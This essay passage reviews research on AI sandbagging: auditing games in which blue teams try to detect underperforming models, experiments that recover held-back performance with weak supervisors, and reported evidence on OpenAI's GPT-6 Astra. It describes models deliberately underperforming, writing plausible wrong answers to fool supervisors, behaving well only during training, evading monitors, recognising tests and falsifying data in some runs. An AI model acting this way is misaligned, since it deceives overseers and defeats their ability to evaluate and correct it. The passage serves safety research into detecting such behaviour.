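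### Spotting a sandbagger and restoring its performance

A developer might also want to know whether a model is sandbagging at all. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared the two problems in a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on some tests and three were harmless. A blue team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers.

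The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. Then it got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's estimate without training | Blue team's estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
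| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team judged only Oak correctly, and it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. With training, it judged Cedar and Maple correctly but got Oak wrong, so it was right about only two of the five models. The estimates may overstate the team's confidence, because to win it had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every harmless model no more than 50%.

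The mistake about Yew shows how much expectations can distort this kind of judgement. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already knew to be harmless, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a bigger model to be more capable, and when Yew wasn't, they grew suspicious of its ordinary mistakes.

Training on a single demonstration of the right task restored the performance of both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, although the blue team had failed to identify them reliably in 240 person-hours. The team trained Cedar repeatedly on one example of Claude Opus solving a test problem, which always raised Cedar's performance above its level with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges where Oak was holding back. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

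Restoring performance was easier than detecting sandbagging because a developer can do it without knowing why the model was underperforming. To detect sandbagging, the blue team had to decide whether an improvement meant that the model had been holding back, but harmless models improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. The size of an improvement was also a poor guide to whether a model had been sandbagging. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so much of the gain from training cannot have come from undoing the sandbagging.

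Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tasks they want to test, rather than rely on detecting sandbagging. They still want better detection, because developers need to know whether models are underperforming on purpose and whether the training has worked. Premise 4 requires only that the developer gets the research, so restored performance would satisfy it. Someone writing an overall safety assessment would also need to know whether the model had been holding back deliberately, which an improved score does not show.

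Prompting and adding random noise restored performance less well than training. Prompts produced inconsistent gains and often helped harmless models as much as sandbaggers. After the game, the researchers also added random noise to the models to try to disrupt whatever made them underperform. The best amount of noise improved scores by an average of about 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and about 4% where they were not. These gains varied a lot from case to case, so the method could not replace training.

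### Where one demonstration stopped helping

Cedar held back on many tests, and training it on one of them often helped with others. For example, training on a demonstration of a science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. Oak held back only on the hacking challenges. Training it on a demonstration from a test of general reasoning raised its score on that test by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score.

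The 2024 study found that recovery carried over well between subjects, but its models had underperformed in every subject. Oak is a better comparison for a model that holds back only on safety research. The developer of such a model could not expect to fix this by training it on ordinary programming. The training would need good examples of safety research, or evaluators who can recognise them.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, a commentary on their own study, Taylor and Bloom call this result disappointing because developers will often struggle to train on the exact task that concerns them. For open-ended research, developers may be unable to write good example answers to train on. They could use reinforcement learning instead if people can judge the research reliably. Otherwise, they have to hope that training on other tasks carries over, as it did for Cedar but not for Oak.

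Recovery therefore depends on the earlier premises. It should be easier for empirical alignment research than for conceptual research, where experts may not agree on which papers to use as demonstrations.

### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

Ryd and colleagues (2026), from the research training programme MATS, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic, tested whether supervisors much less capable than a model can use training to recover the work it holds back. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* reports the study's design and results.

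One team prepared a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that deliberately gave wrong but plausible answers up to 90% of the time. A second team tried to restore the model's performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming. The second team had ten example answers it knew were correct, plus supervision from either GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, or Llama 3.1-8B, a very weak one. The first team knew the training methods and could prepare for them, so the results should be cautious estimates.

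The table gives the share of the model's full performance that each method recovered, according to The Decoder.

| Training method | Share of performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating the very weak supervisor's answers | 40% on mathematics |
| Imitating the ten correct answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement alone | None in nearly all mathematics runs |
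| Imitating a supervisor, then reinforcement | 88–99%, even with the very weak supervisor |

Imitation worked surprisingly well, even though the supervisors often made mistakes. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, a model can outperform the supervisor it imitates. But imitating a supervisor that was too weak recovered less than half of the mathematics performance.

Reinforcement failed in different ways depending on where the rewards came from. When a weaker model gave the rewards, the sandbagging model learned to write wrong answers that sounded right, so its rewards rose but its accuracy did not. An evaluator who always accepts one kind of bad paper creates the same problem. When the team used only the ten problems with known answers, the rewards were reliable, but the model rarely tried a correct answer. A model resisting training might likewise avoid producing the work that training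 would reinforce.

Combining the methods solved both problems. Imitation got the model to try correct answers, and reinforcement then made them more common. Imitation also weakened the model's ability to mislead its supervisor. The combination worked even on a version that had learned to fool the supervisor before this training began.

However, training recovered much less when the model could tell training from real use. With the very weak supervisor, the share recovered fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, reinforcement partly reversed the gains from imitation, because the model gave correct answers during training and went back to wrong ones afterwards.

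The study is the best support so far for the hope that imperfect evaluators can get held-back work out of a model. It is particularly encouraging that ten correct answers recovered so much, since experts could probably agree on ten excellent alignment papers. But all the questions were short and had definite answers. The Decoder notes that a model doing research over many steps would have many more chances to do worse than it could, for instance by making a logical error that is hard to find.

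Ryd and colleagues had the right answers, so they could also see when rewards rose without any gain in accuracy. A developer who trains a model on reviewers' ratings of conceptual research would see the ratings rise but have no separate measure of quality to check them against.

### Models that underperform by their own choice

In all these experiments, researchers made the models underperform. A scheming model would underperform for its own reasons, and that difference could make recovery easier or harder.

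Recovery may well be harder in a real case. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models followed a simple rule about when to perform well, while a real model's behaviour might depend on the situation in more complicated ways. They had also trained the models to perform well with the password, which may have made the good behaviour unusually easy to bring back. If a model had never shown its ability, reinforcement learning might have no good behaviour to reward.

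Roger adds that his models had seen correct answers during training, whereas a schemer might use general reasoning to find a solution that appears nowhere in its training data. He suggests a closer test with an ability that a model has never practised directly. For example, a model may be good at doing mathematics in Welsh only because it is good at mathematics and at Welsh. Nobody had run this experiment when he gave the talk.

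Behaviour learned in late fine-tuning may also be easier to undo than behaviour learned from the start of training. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models on an artificial task. Models that had hidden an ability throughout training needed two to four times as much data to recover it as models that had learned to hide it later. They still recovered it with a small amount of data overall, which is fairly reassuring.

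But a real schemer might be easier to detect. Taylor and Bloom think their sandbagging models probably did not internally represent themselves as holding back. A model with a purpose of its own might have to reason about when to underperform, and developers could notice this in its written reasoning or by questioning it. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers without accusing any of the three harmless models. At least one of those sandbaggers probably had a clearer idea that it was underperforming, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes.

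One reader called the lack of this self-understanding "a pretty fundamental limitation" of the auditing game and expected very different results if models had it. That seems a fair criticism of the game's findings on detection. It applies less to the findings on recovery, because training acts on what a model does whether or not the model has a reason for doing it. But a model with a reason to hold back might also have a reason to behave well only in training, and recovery was worst when the model could do that.

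### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the company's system card, as quoted by Transformer, if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and wrote that he was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging or sabotaging its work on safety tasks it did not like.

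OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told the model to underperform. Astra did so without alerting even the monitors OpenAI had designed to catch sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that such findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to avoid detection. They show that Astra can hold back unnoticed when asked to, not that it does so without being asked. Williams worries about what it does without being asked, but Transformer reports no experiment supporting that worry.

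OpenAI also has evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had both models continue 54,218 real programming tasks from inside the company, with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 cases and by Sol in 73. These figures are weak evidence about sandbagging, because the serious cases that OpenAI describes involve a model doing too much, such as using a password without permission. A model that quietly did mediocre research might never be flagged. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does, so some of the drop could come from cases the monitor missed.

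Two outside groups tested behaviour closer to what Williams fears. The UK's AI Security Institute had Astra help with safety research in a simulated AI company, without asking it to do anything wrong. The institute found no sabotage and very few refusals. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

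These results are evidence against frequent, blatant sabotage. They are weaker evidence against a model doing slightly worse than it could, because nobody knows how good its best safety research would be. Astra also often recognises tests. In Apollo's evaluation, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested in about 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI found that when neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the programming tasks, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

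If OpenAI can't reliably detect sandbagging, it could follow the advice from the auditing game and train Astra on excellent examples of the safety work it wants. It could then measure whether the model improves on tasks with checkable answers. An improvement would be useful whatever its cause. But Astra is far more capable than any model in the recovery experiments. If it can also tell training from real use, good results during training might not last.
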